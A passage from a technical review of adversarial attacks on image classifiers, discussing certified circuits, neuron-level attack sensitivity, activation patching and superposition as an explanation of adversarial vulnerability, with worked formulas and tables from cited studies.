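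Finding the smallest faithful circuit requires a different search, under the same condition, for blocking sets. These are groups of components whose joint removal makes a faithful circuit impossible. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. If the search finds only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest collection that covers them is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. On MNIST, a search for blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier queries per image. Some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could have met the condition.

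The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ in the example are both perfectly faithful but share no components, which is a problem for anyone hoping to repair a circuit. Findings from either one about how the output responds to an attack also apply to the full network, but findings about which component is responsible do not, because repairing $v_1$ would leave the other route unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many behaviours in real models depend on several redundant pathways, which often makes it hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient for one of them.

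### Would other images have given the same circuit?

The choice of example images can also determine which of several possible circuits a method finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept a language task fixed, varied only how common the words in the examples were, and found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation.

Anani and colleagues deal with this by voting across many runs. For each ImageNet category, they start with 50 photographs and delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20. They run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on the remaining photographs, and do this 1,000 times with different random deletions. A component goes into the circuit if it is selected in more than 95 per cent of runs, and stays out if it is rejected in more than 95 per cent. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out.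 A statistical correction allows for the limited number of runs, so that all these decisions are right with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The guarantee covers a number of edits to the set of photographs, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one. For a voting threshold $\tau$ and deletion probability $p$, that number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 \approx 1.17$, which rounds down to one edit. If someone replaces one photograph, the random deletion removes it in 60 per cent of runs, so the replacement can affect at most 40 per cent of the votes. A component with 95 per cent of the votes therefore keeps at least 55 per cent, which is still a majority. If someone replaces two photographs, the deletion removes both in only 36 per cent of runs, and the component could fall to 31 per cent.

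Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority can't flip after the edits, which is a little weaker than their claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same. A component that fell from 96 to 56 per cent would still have a majority, but it would miss the 95 per cent threshold and drop out of a newly computed circuit.

Deleting more photographs gives a stronger guarantee. With $p = 0.99$ and the same threshold, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but a set of 50 photographs shrinks to one or none in most runs, and the circuits get worse. With 1,000 photographs per category, the method could cover 59 edits and still beat the ordinary circuits on every test set. Because the scores for each photograph can be stored and reused, 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

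### Better than the model, and therefore different from it

The certified circuits did well on unfamiliar images. The table gives results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with each type of circuit at its most accurate size. All the circuits were found using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
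| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 27 to 42 per cent of the channels, compared with 40 to 70 per cent for the ordinary ones. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement, because a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did less well. In a vision transformer, the two types of circuit differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

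These figures measure how often the circuits were right, not how often they agreed with the model. Anani and colleagues tested each category's circuit only on images of that category, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. On ImageNet-A, the circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the model 7 per cent, so they must have disagreed on at least 87 per cent of the images.

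The method may leave out exactly what an attacker would use. The certified circuit for digital watches excludes neurons that respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches but aren't part of a watch. Excluding them gives a cleaner account of the concept. But if a wrist makes the full model more likely to predict a watch, an attacker could exploit that, and the circuit would not reveal it.

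Voting still seems useful for early vision, with agreement tested separately. Hamblin and colleagues add up each kernel's score over 2,000 photographs, so a replication could store the scores for each photograph and recount the votes with little extra computation. Deleting 99 per cent of the photographs would leave about 20 per run, as many as Anani and colleagues had in their main experiments.

### Would an early neuron be cheaper to certify?

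Both methods have so far certified circuits for a model's final outputs. A circuit for a neuron in the first few layers looks easier to certify, because the neuron depends on fewer layers and a smaller patch of the image. Nobody seems to have tried it, so this is an inference from the sizes involved.

A neuron at one position in conv2d2, the third layer of InceptionV1, depends on a patch of 19×19 pixels in three colours. That is 1,083 input values, compared with 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 network. Between the pixels and the neuron are 3,136 activations in the first layer (7×7 positions in 64 channels) and 576 in the second, for a total of 3,712 ReLUs, compared with about 4,200 in the CIFAR-10 network. The problem is therefore about as large as one that Hadad and colleagues could already handle, although the max-pool and normalisation step in between would loosen the bounds.

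The advantage disappears quickly in later layers. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the best-known curve detectors are, has a receptive field of 91×91 pixels. This covers 43×43 positions in the first layer, or 118,336 activations in that layer alone, about 38 times as many as for a neuron in conv2d2. Pruning wouldn't reduce this number much, because the verifier has to run the full neuron as well as the circuit.

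When a verifier can't finish, PGD can still search the region for the image on which $|f - c|$ is largest, just as it searches for the image that most changes a neuron. If it finds a difference of 0.3, then $t$ is at least 0.3. Finding only small differences is encouraging but doesn't prove that $t$ is small. Ladner and Althoff used attacks to get a lower bound on the worst difference and a verifier to get an upper bound. Both bounds rose in the later layers of GPT-2, so the growing gap there was not just a weakness of the verifier.

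## What does an adversarial attack do to one neuron and its circuit?

Most adversarial attacks are designed to change a classifier's final answer, and they change the responses of early neurons only as a side effect. To find out how fragile an early neuron is, we have to attack it directly. We can calculate the worst attack exactly for a neuron in the first layer, but we have to search for it in later layers. Researchers have mostly done this search on neurons just before the network scores the categories.

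### Measuring an attack on one neuron

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, define a neuron's adversarial sensitivity on an image $x$ as the largest change in its activation $h$ that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause:

$$s(x,\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left| h(x+\delta) - h(x) \right|$$

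They average this over many images, then divide by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation on ordinary images because activations have no natural unit. A shift of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10.

The attacker searches twice, once to raise the activation and once to lower it, and keeps the larger shift. Guo and colleagues used PGD with 100 random starts. They first searched within twice the intended budget and then reduced it to the intended size, which led to stronger attacks. For an early neuron, it makes sense to attack the sum before the ReLU, because an attack that raises that sum from −0.5 to −0.1 brings the neuron much closer to responding even though its output stays at zero.

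In a normally trained ResNet-50, attacks shifted neurons in the last layer before the category scores by more than ten times their usual standard deviation. The shifts were much smaller in two adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues also attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of its visual system. The monkey's neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as those in the normal ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those in the adversarially trained networks. They may be more sensitive than this, because the researchers had to design the attacks on an approximate model of them.

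In the monkey, a change of length 4 was also enough, on average, to make a picture from a recording site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as the pictures that site normally responds to most. For comparison, switching a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. So knowing which pictures activate a neuron most may not help much in predicting how it responds to slightly altered ones. InceptionV1's curve detectors have passed many tests beyond a check of which pictures activate them most, but none of those tests looked for the worst possible pixel change.

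No published study appears to report this measure for InceptionV1's early neurons. Limiting the change to each pixel would suit these neurons better than limiting the total length of the perturbation, which can be a very loose limit for a single early neuron.

### The worst attack on a first-layer neuron

A first-layer neuron multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the products, so a pixel change $\eta$ shifts its sum by $w \cdot \eta$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the largest shift when no pixel value may change by more than $e$. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $e$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $e$. All the contributions then have the same sign:

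$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le e} w \cdot \eta = e \sum_i |w_i| = e\,m\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights and $m$ is their average absolute value. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 has 147 weights. Suppose their average size is 0.05 and $e$ is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The largest shift is then 147 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.23. If we prune the neuron to its 30 largest weights, and their average size is 0.15, the largest shift falls to 30 × 0.15 × 8/255, or about 0.14. The 117 weights we removed average only 0.024, but they account for 39 per cent of the largest shift before pruning.

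These invented weights also show how much the result depends on the type of disturbance. If an attacker can change the pixels by a total length $r$, the best change is proportional to the weights and produces a shift of $r\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. Squaring makes small weights count for much less, as it also does with random noise.

| Disturbance | All 147 weights | 30 largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
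| Worst case, total length 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Typical shift, each pixel value randomly raised or lowered by 8/255 | 0.027 | 0.026 |

(For the last two rows, all the weights within each group are the same size.) Testing the pruned neuron with random noise would suggest that pruning had changed almost nothing. Training on random noise also gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of noise, and the classifiers still misclassified 86 and 90 per cent of attacked images. With adversarial training, the error rate was 18 per cent.

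On a real network, some images allow a smaller shift than the formula gives, because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. The limit $e$ must also be in the same units as the network's input. GoogLeNet rescales its pixels, which makes the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image about 0.007. Changing every pixel value by that much was enough to make it misclassify a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose that change by applying the first-layer rule to the whole network, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) amounts to a single large step of PGD. It is exact for a weighted sum but approximate for anything with ReLUs.

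### When a smaller shift is a real gain

If the pruned neuron stands in for the original in a study of attacks, the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is an error, because the original can still shift by 0.23. If the pruned neuron will replace the original in the network, the fall may be an improvement, but only if the neuron still responds to what it is supposed to detect, since setting all its weights to zero would also protect it from attacks while making it useless.

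Suppose the full neuron responds to its preferred edge with 2.0. An attack can remove 0.23 of that, or 11.5 per cent, but it can remove only 0.14 from the pruned neuron's response. If the pruned neuron still responds with 1.8, that is a loss of about 8 per cent. If its response has dropped to 1.0, the loss is 14 per cent, and pruning has made the neuron more fragile. The full and pruned neurons lose the same percentage when the pruned one responds with about 1.22. Amplifying a weak response in the next layer doesn't help, because that amplifies the attack's effect by the same factor.

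Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights in a digit classifier's first layer. Even with a coefficient of 0.0025, training got stuck at more than 5 per cent error on the training images. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit. The penalty shrinks the weights that detect the edge along with those that only help the attacker. Pruning can be more selective, but we still have to judge it by how much of the response remains.

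### How a shift grows through the layers

Extending the first-layer formula to the next layer, by multiplying each neuron's largest shift by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results, gives a valid upper limit. The limit is often very loose, because the neurons share input pixels and can't all have their worst-case shifts at once. For example, with a limit of 0.03 per pixel, each of the two opposite edge detectors described earlier has a sum that can shift by 0.18, so the calculation gives 0.36 for a neuron that adds their outputs. But any pixel change that raises one detector's sum lowers the other's by the same amount, so the true maximum is 0.18. For a real neuron beyond the first layer, PGD gives a more useful figure, though it may miss the worst case.

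How much a layer enlarges a change also depends on the direction of the change. For example, a layer with 100 inputs might triple changes in one direction and halve them in the other 99. A random change would then shrink to about 0.58 of its original length. An attacker who can align a change of the same original length with the tripled direction makes it about five times as large as the random one after a single layer.

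*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared FGSM attacks with random noise of the same size and found that the adversarial changes grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. There, the adversarial changes were much more closely aligned than elsewhere with the direction that the final block amplified most.

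Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this growth in four networks on each of three datasets. At each stage, they divided the average squared change in the activations by the same figure for the stage before. They compared attacks with harmless changes (cropping, mirroring and random noise). In 88 per cent of attacked images, at least one step between stages enlarged the change beyond the usual range for harmless ones, compared with 4 per cent of harmlessly changed images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70 per cent of the total growth.

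In ten of the twelve cases, the largest step was usually late in the network. On CIFAR-10, it was the final step to the category scores. On CIFAR-100, and for the two ResNets on ImageNet, it was in the last group of convolutional layers. But in both VGG networks on ImageNet, it was most often between the pixels and the first group of layers, so we can't assume that early vision merely passes an attack along.

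The location of the largest step is weak evidence by itself because it depends partly on how each layer scales its activations. Doubling one layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's answers unchanged but quadruples the measured growth at one step and quarters it at the next. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this problem because rescaling affects both kinds of change equally.

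*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the features active at each stage of a ResNet-18. FGSM increased the count by a factor of about 1.3 from the first layer through the middle of the network, but barely increased it in the last stage. The largest change came from PGD, the stronger attack, which increased the count in the last stage by a factor of 2.8.

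*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that when PGD makes a network classify a cat as a dog, neurons important for "dog" become more active and neurons important for "cat" become less active. Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built *Bluff*, a tool that draws these changes in InceptionV1, from mixed3a onwards. In one surprising case, an attack that made the network classify a diamondback snake as a vine snake, which is green, activated several neurons that respond to blue. In this example, the weaker of two attacks used more neurons that neither snake normally activates.

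*Bluff* is more useful for forming explanations than for testing them. It shows only the most active neurons in each layer. It marks neurons that an attack makes less active, but it scores each connection by the largest signal passing through it, so it can leave out the negative connections through which one neuron suppresses another. It also doesn't block any routes to see whether the attack fails.

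### Aiming at one sensitive neuron

An attack on a neuron matters to the whole model only if the resulting shift can change the answer. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, therefore work in the opposite direction from Guo and colleagues. They ask how far a neuron's output would have to move, with everything else fixed, before the model changed its answer. For a neuron $i$ in the layer just before the category scores, the answer is a simple formula:

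$$\Delta(i,x) = \frac{l_y - l_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y} - W_{i,y}}$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct category $y$ over a rival $\hat y$. The denominator is the difference between the neuron's weights to the two categories. If the correct category leads by 6 points and the neuron's weight to the rival is 0.5 higher, the neuron has to rise by 12 to erase that lead. A neuron with a small $\Delta$ is sensitive because a small change in it is enough to erase the lead.

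To attack through such a neuron, Suri and Evans compute the scores the model would give if the neuron moved by $\Delta$, then search for an image within the budget that produces those scores. They also try several neurons separately, starting with the most sensitive, and count a success if any attempt works. The table gives the percentage of images for which each attack succeeded, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

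| Model | Accuracy on clean images | PGD | Best single neuron | Best 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0 | 99.9 | 34.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (pixel limit) | 78.3 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (length limit) | 86.7 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for low sensitivity | 92.9 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
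| ImageNet, adversarially trained (pixel limit) | 62.4 | 62.3 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

On the standard ImageNet model, an attack aimed at one neuron works nearly as well as an attack on the whole model. The altered pixels also move many other neurons, so this success doesn't show that the targeted neuron causes the error. Suri and Evans found that attacks succeeded even when aimed at neurons that barely vary and could probably never move by the required $\Delta$. In those cases, the neuron must have only guided the search in a useful direction.

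On CIFAR-10, the standard and adversarially trained models had similar distributions of $\Delta$, although the adversarially trained ones were much harder to attack. Presumably they resist attacks because changes to the pixels can't move their neurons as far. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that attacks shift neurons much less in adversarially trained networks, though the two studies used different models and measures.

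Suri and Evans first hoped to make models more robust by removing their sensitive neurons. But removing the most sensitive 20 per cent lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, all of them insensitive, made almost no difference.

They then changed the training to reward a large $\Delta$, but this failed because the model could satisfy the reward by inflating its scores or shrinking its weights. They replaced the reward with two penalties, one for neurons whose weight to the correct category differs greatly from their weights to the others, and one for any single neuron that contributes a large share of a category's lead. Training took only slightly longer than usual, and the model kept almost all of its accuracy on clean images.

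The gain in robustness is smaller than it first appears. Suri and Evans point out that the new model is slightly more robust to PGD than the one adversarially trained for the same pixel limit. But the 16-neuron attack succeeded on 66.9 per cent of images with the new model and 47.9 per cent with the adversarially trained one, so PGD must have missed many adversarial images. Attacks built on the standard model also often fooled the new one, and Suri and Evans suspect this is because the two have similar decision boundaries. Part of the apparent gain may come from gradients that are harder to follow.

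The formula for $\Delta$ works only in the last layer, so none of these measurements cover early neurons. Li and colleagues also ranked only the neurons in the last convolutional layer, because these affect the prediction most directly and respond to recognisable objects. Early neurons therefore have the fewest measurements, even though their correct responses are the easiest to specify.

### Restoring clean activations

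Activation patching can test any layer. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project for a Stanford course in 2024, used it on GoogLeNet. They ran the network on an attacked image, replaced one neuron's activations with those from the clean image, and let the rest of the computation continue. The patch effect measures how much of the damage this undoes:

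$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{attacked}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here $L$ is the correct category's lead over the category the attacker wanted. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change this lead, and 1 means it restored the original lead.

Rathi and Yu used 256 ImageNet photographs and a PGD attack of ten small steps towards a randomly chosen category, which reduced the network's accuracy from 74 per cent to zero. They then patched every convolutional neuron in turn for every photograph. In one typical example, the average patch effect was 0.002, while a single neuron near the end of the network had an effect of 0.208. Across all the photographs, the best neuron's effect was about 0.2 above the average. This hundredfold gap is more convincing than their statistical test, which confirmed that the best effects were above zero, because the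 largest of several thousand values nearly always will be.

Rathi and Yu found no universal "adversarial neuron". The 256 photographs had 184 different best neurons. They found 54 different best neurons when they attacked one photograph towards 256 different categories, and 87 when they attacked 256 photographs towards the same category. The best neuron therefore depends on both the original image and the attacker's target.

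Small circuits did somewhat better than single neurons. Rathi and Yu used ACDC, an automatic method that keeps a component only if patching it has a large enough effect. Most of the resulting circuits had two or three neurons, and the largest had 11. Patching a whole circuit had an average effect of 0.26, which is often too small to restore the correct category. If that category led by 10 points before the attack and trailed by 10 after it, the patch would leave it trailing by 4.8. In one case, patching a circuit did change the network's answer from "ox" back to "wooden spoon", with 99.8 per cent confidence, but Rathi and Yu don't say how often this happened.

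Rathi and Yu also tried to repair the attacked image by adjusting its pixels until the best neuron's activations matched their clean values. The network then classified 22 per cent of the images correctly. Only 7 per cent kept the label the attack had given them, so roughly 70 per cent got a label that was neither that one nor the network's original one. Without a control using a random neuron or random pixel changes, it's hard to know how much of the recovery depended on the chosen neuron. They note that the method can't serve as a defence because it requires the clean activations.

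In 254 of the 256 cases, the best neuron was in layer 32 or later. GoogLeNet has 57 convolutional layers, counting every branch separately, and the first 15 make up early vision. Rathi and Yu conclude that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Every difference in a late layer must pass through the first, so patching all 64 first-layer neurons would undo the attack completely. If each neuron contributed equally and their effects simply added up, patching one would undo less than 2 per cent of the attack's effect. The experiment shows that an attack doesn't depend on any single early neuron, but not how much the early neurons change together or whether a modest group of them matters more than the rest.

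### The missing experiment

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes how García-Carrasco and colleagues earlier found the circuit for a task in the language model GPT-2 Small, generated adversarial inputs and located the components those inputs affected. In vision, Hadad and colleagues checked whether extracted circuits still match their networks when the pixels change slightly, but they didn't compare how much an attack can change the output of each. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to defend against a different kind of attack, in which written words appear in pictures.

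*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether attacks on CLIP still work when the model is simplified by replacing its activations with sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of them. The reconstructions may have filtered out some of the attack, but the model still misclassified most attacked images. No published study appears to have tested whether attacks still work on an extracted early-vision circuit.

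The basic experiment would compare a full neuron with its isolated circuit, using the same images and the same perturbation budget. A line detector in conv2d2 would be a good first choice, because its patch is small and its correct response is easy to specify. After extracting circuits of several sizes, the researchers would fix the values that replace the missing parts and fit one scale and one bias on separate images. Then they would run PGD from many random starts, both to raise and to lower the response of the full neuron and of each circuit. Finally, they would run the images made to attack the neuron through the circuits, and vice versa. Dividing all the shifts in response by the full neuron's standard deviation on clean images would make them comparable.

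This gives four shifts for each image. For the invented first-layer neuron with 147 weights, we can fill them in without running anything, before the division:

| | Attack designed on the full neuron | Attack designed on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the full neuron | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Shift in the isolated circuit | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The attack designed on the circuit transfers completely to the full neuron, because it doesn't change the pixels under the removed weights. The effect of the attack designed on the full neuron is 0.09 smaller on the circuit, because that part of the effect acts through the removed weights.

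With several layers, an attack on the circuit can also fail on the full neuron. Suppose the neuron receives one input with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1, and pruning has removed the second. A pixel change that raises both inputs by 0.2 leaves the full neuron's activation unchanged but raises the circuit's by 0.2. The circuit then has a weakness that the network doesn't, so repairing it would be wasted effort.

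The four shifts also help check PGD's search. Within each row, the attack designed on that row's system should be at least as strong as the one designed on the other. If it isn't, PGD has missed a better attack, as it did on Suri and Evans's retrained model. If a verifier shows that the circuit and the neuron never differ by more than $t$, their shifts under the same attack must agree to within $2t$.

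Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would show how much of each shift is specific to attacks. Comparing the circuit with random circuits that have the same number of kernels would show whether the selected connections contribute more to the neuron's vulnerability than others do. The images should include some to which the neuron should not respond, because an attack can make it detect a line that isn't there as well as miss one that is. Drawn lines would suit this test, and photographs would show whether the result holds on ordinary images.

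An attack on one neuron finds the worst case for that neuron, but an attacker targeting the classifier may never use it. The researchers should therefore also run ordinary attacks on InceptionV1's final answer and measure how far they move the same neuron and circuit. If the shifts are tiny, making this neuron more robust probably won't help the model much. If they are large, the researchers should next patch whole families of early neurons, such as all the line detectors, and measure how much of the correct category's lead returns.

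## Are circuits fragile because features share neurons?

Much of the worst-case shift in a neuron's activation can come from small weights that hardly matter on ordinary photographs. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, would explain why a trained network has so many of these weights. The features have to share neurons, so a later neuron that reads one feature also picks up traces of others. An attacker could then change that neuron's activation by slightly activating many of the other features. Results from very small networks support this idea, but the evidence from real image classifiers is mixed, and a rival explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to patterns in the training data.

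### How features come to share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ in the space of a layer's activations. If $x_i$ is the feature's strength, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i x_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$. When every direction has length 1, this gives

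$$v_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \ne j} x_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Each term depends on the overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles. A layer with 20 neurons can have at most 20 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a 21st feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

Whether training produces this interference depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often each is absent. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

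If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and one is active at strength 1, the overlap between directions gives its two neighbours readings of 0.31 and the other two features readings of −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings. But if the two features on either side of a third are active together, the third reads 0.62, and the bias cancels only half of it. Sparse features are rarely active together in this way on ordinary inputs.

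### Fifty small nudges

An attacker can make them coincide. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. On a typical photograph, perhaps two of them are fully active, which adds 0.2 to the target's reading, and a bias of −0.2 removes it. If an attacker nudges all 50 by just 0.2, the interference is

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1.0$$

After the bias, the feature's activation is still 0.8, even though the feature isn't in the image. Nudges of the same size in random directions would typically add up to only 0.14, which the bias would remove.

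How much the overlaps help an attacker depends on how the attack is limited. If each feature can move by at most 0.2, the overlaps increase the largest possible shift in the target sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. If the limit is instead on the total length of the change, the best attack mostly moves the target itself, and the overlaps increase the shift by only 22 per cent. Interference therefore matters most when an attacker can change many things slightly, as a cap on each pixel allows.

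The example assumes that the attacker can nudge each feature separately. On a real image, the attacker changes pixels, and many early features depend on the same pixels, so some combinations of nudges may be impossible.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis followed it up in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden numbers and tries to rebuild them:

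$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature the network learns has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the approximate number of learned features per dimension. If the network stores all 100 features, their typical overlap must be at least about 0.2, however it arranges them.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time. Networks stored more features when the features were sparser. They then attacked each network with one gradient step, limited to a tenth of the average input's length. They added a little random noise first because a ReLU that is off has a gradient of zero.

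The networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. The dip probably occurs because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look safer, because fewer of their ReLUs are on. Their adversarial training experiment is a better check, since it compares networks at the same sparsity. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the robust networks resisted attacks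 better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of existing ResNet-18s that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

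### What the feature counts suggest about early vision

If attacks work through interference, they should activate features that a clean image does not. Gorton and Lewis counted the active autoencoder features at each stage of ResNet-18, averaged over 100,000 images. They used two attacks, PGD and FGSM, a weaker single-step method.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
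| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD adds only four active features in the first layer but 225 in the last stage. FGSM has the opposite pattern, with its largest relative increases in the first layer and stage 1. (The paper's text describes FGSM's increase as staying at about 1.3 times through stage 3, but the counts give 1.10 times in stage 2 and 1.03 in stage 3.)

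Oddly, the weaker attack, FGSM, activates more first-layer features. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, so it probably adds more fine-grained noise, and edge features respond to noise. The first-layer count may therefore reflect noise in the image more than how well the attack works. Counts for random noise of the same size would help settle this, but Gorton and Lewis don't report any.

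The counts suggest that a strong attack activates few new features in early vision and that interference builds up through the later layers. But they are a crude measure, because a line feature that falls from 2.0 to 1.2 still counts as one active feature despite losing 40 per cent of its response.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks work because of interference, it should be possible to calculate the best attack from the overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a small classifier. Its inputs are pieces of evidence for different classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a bottleneck that holds fewer numbers than there are classes. Because the correct answer depends only on simple sums,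 the researchers could confirm that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

Let $W_e$ be the weights into the bottleneck and $w_A$ the direction along which the network reads class A. For a fixed total length, the change $\delta$ that most favours class B over class A satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_B - w_A)$$

In these networks, the evidence for each class enters the bottleneck along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class C in proportion to $w_C \cdot (w_B - w_A)$.

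Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions, where A is $(1, 0)$ and B is $(0, 1)$. If C is halfway between them, at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the product is zero and the best attack does not change the evidence for C. If C is at $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the attack changes the evidence for A, B and C in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The evidence for C then changes most, although it has nothing to do with whether the input is an A or a B.

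The attacks that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero. A close match is expected because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of B's lead over A, and PGD follows gradients. An attack that uses no gradients still scored 0.55 on the largest network, which is stronger evidence.

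Stronger evidence comes from varying the number of classes and the width of the bottleneck. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Width of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

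Adding classes might make a network easier to attack even without superposition, since the attacker has more wrong answers to aim for. This effect seems minor, because accuracy under attack in the table is 11.1 per cent with 8 classes in 2 dimensions but 87.2 per cent with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

The overlaps also help explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If we rotate all of a network's directions together, its weights change, but its overlaps and the best attack against it stay the same. Two networks with the same overlaps therefore have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on data with different correlations between the classes. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements in separately trained networks was 0.18 when the classes were independent and 0.92 when a single pattern of correlation linked them all. As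 the arrangements became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

### A wider bottleneck barely helps a real classifier

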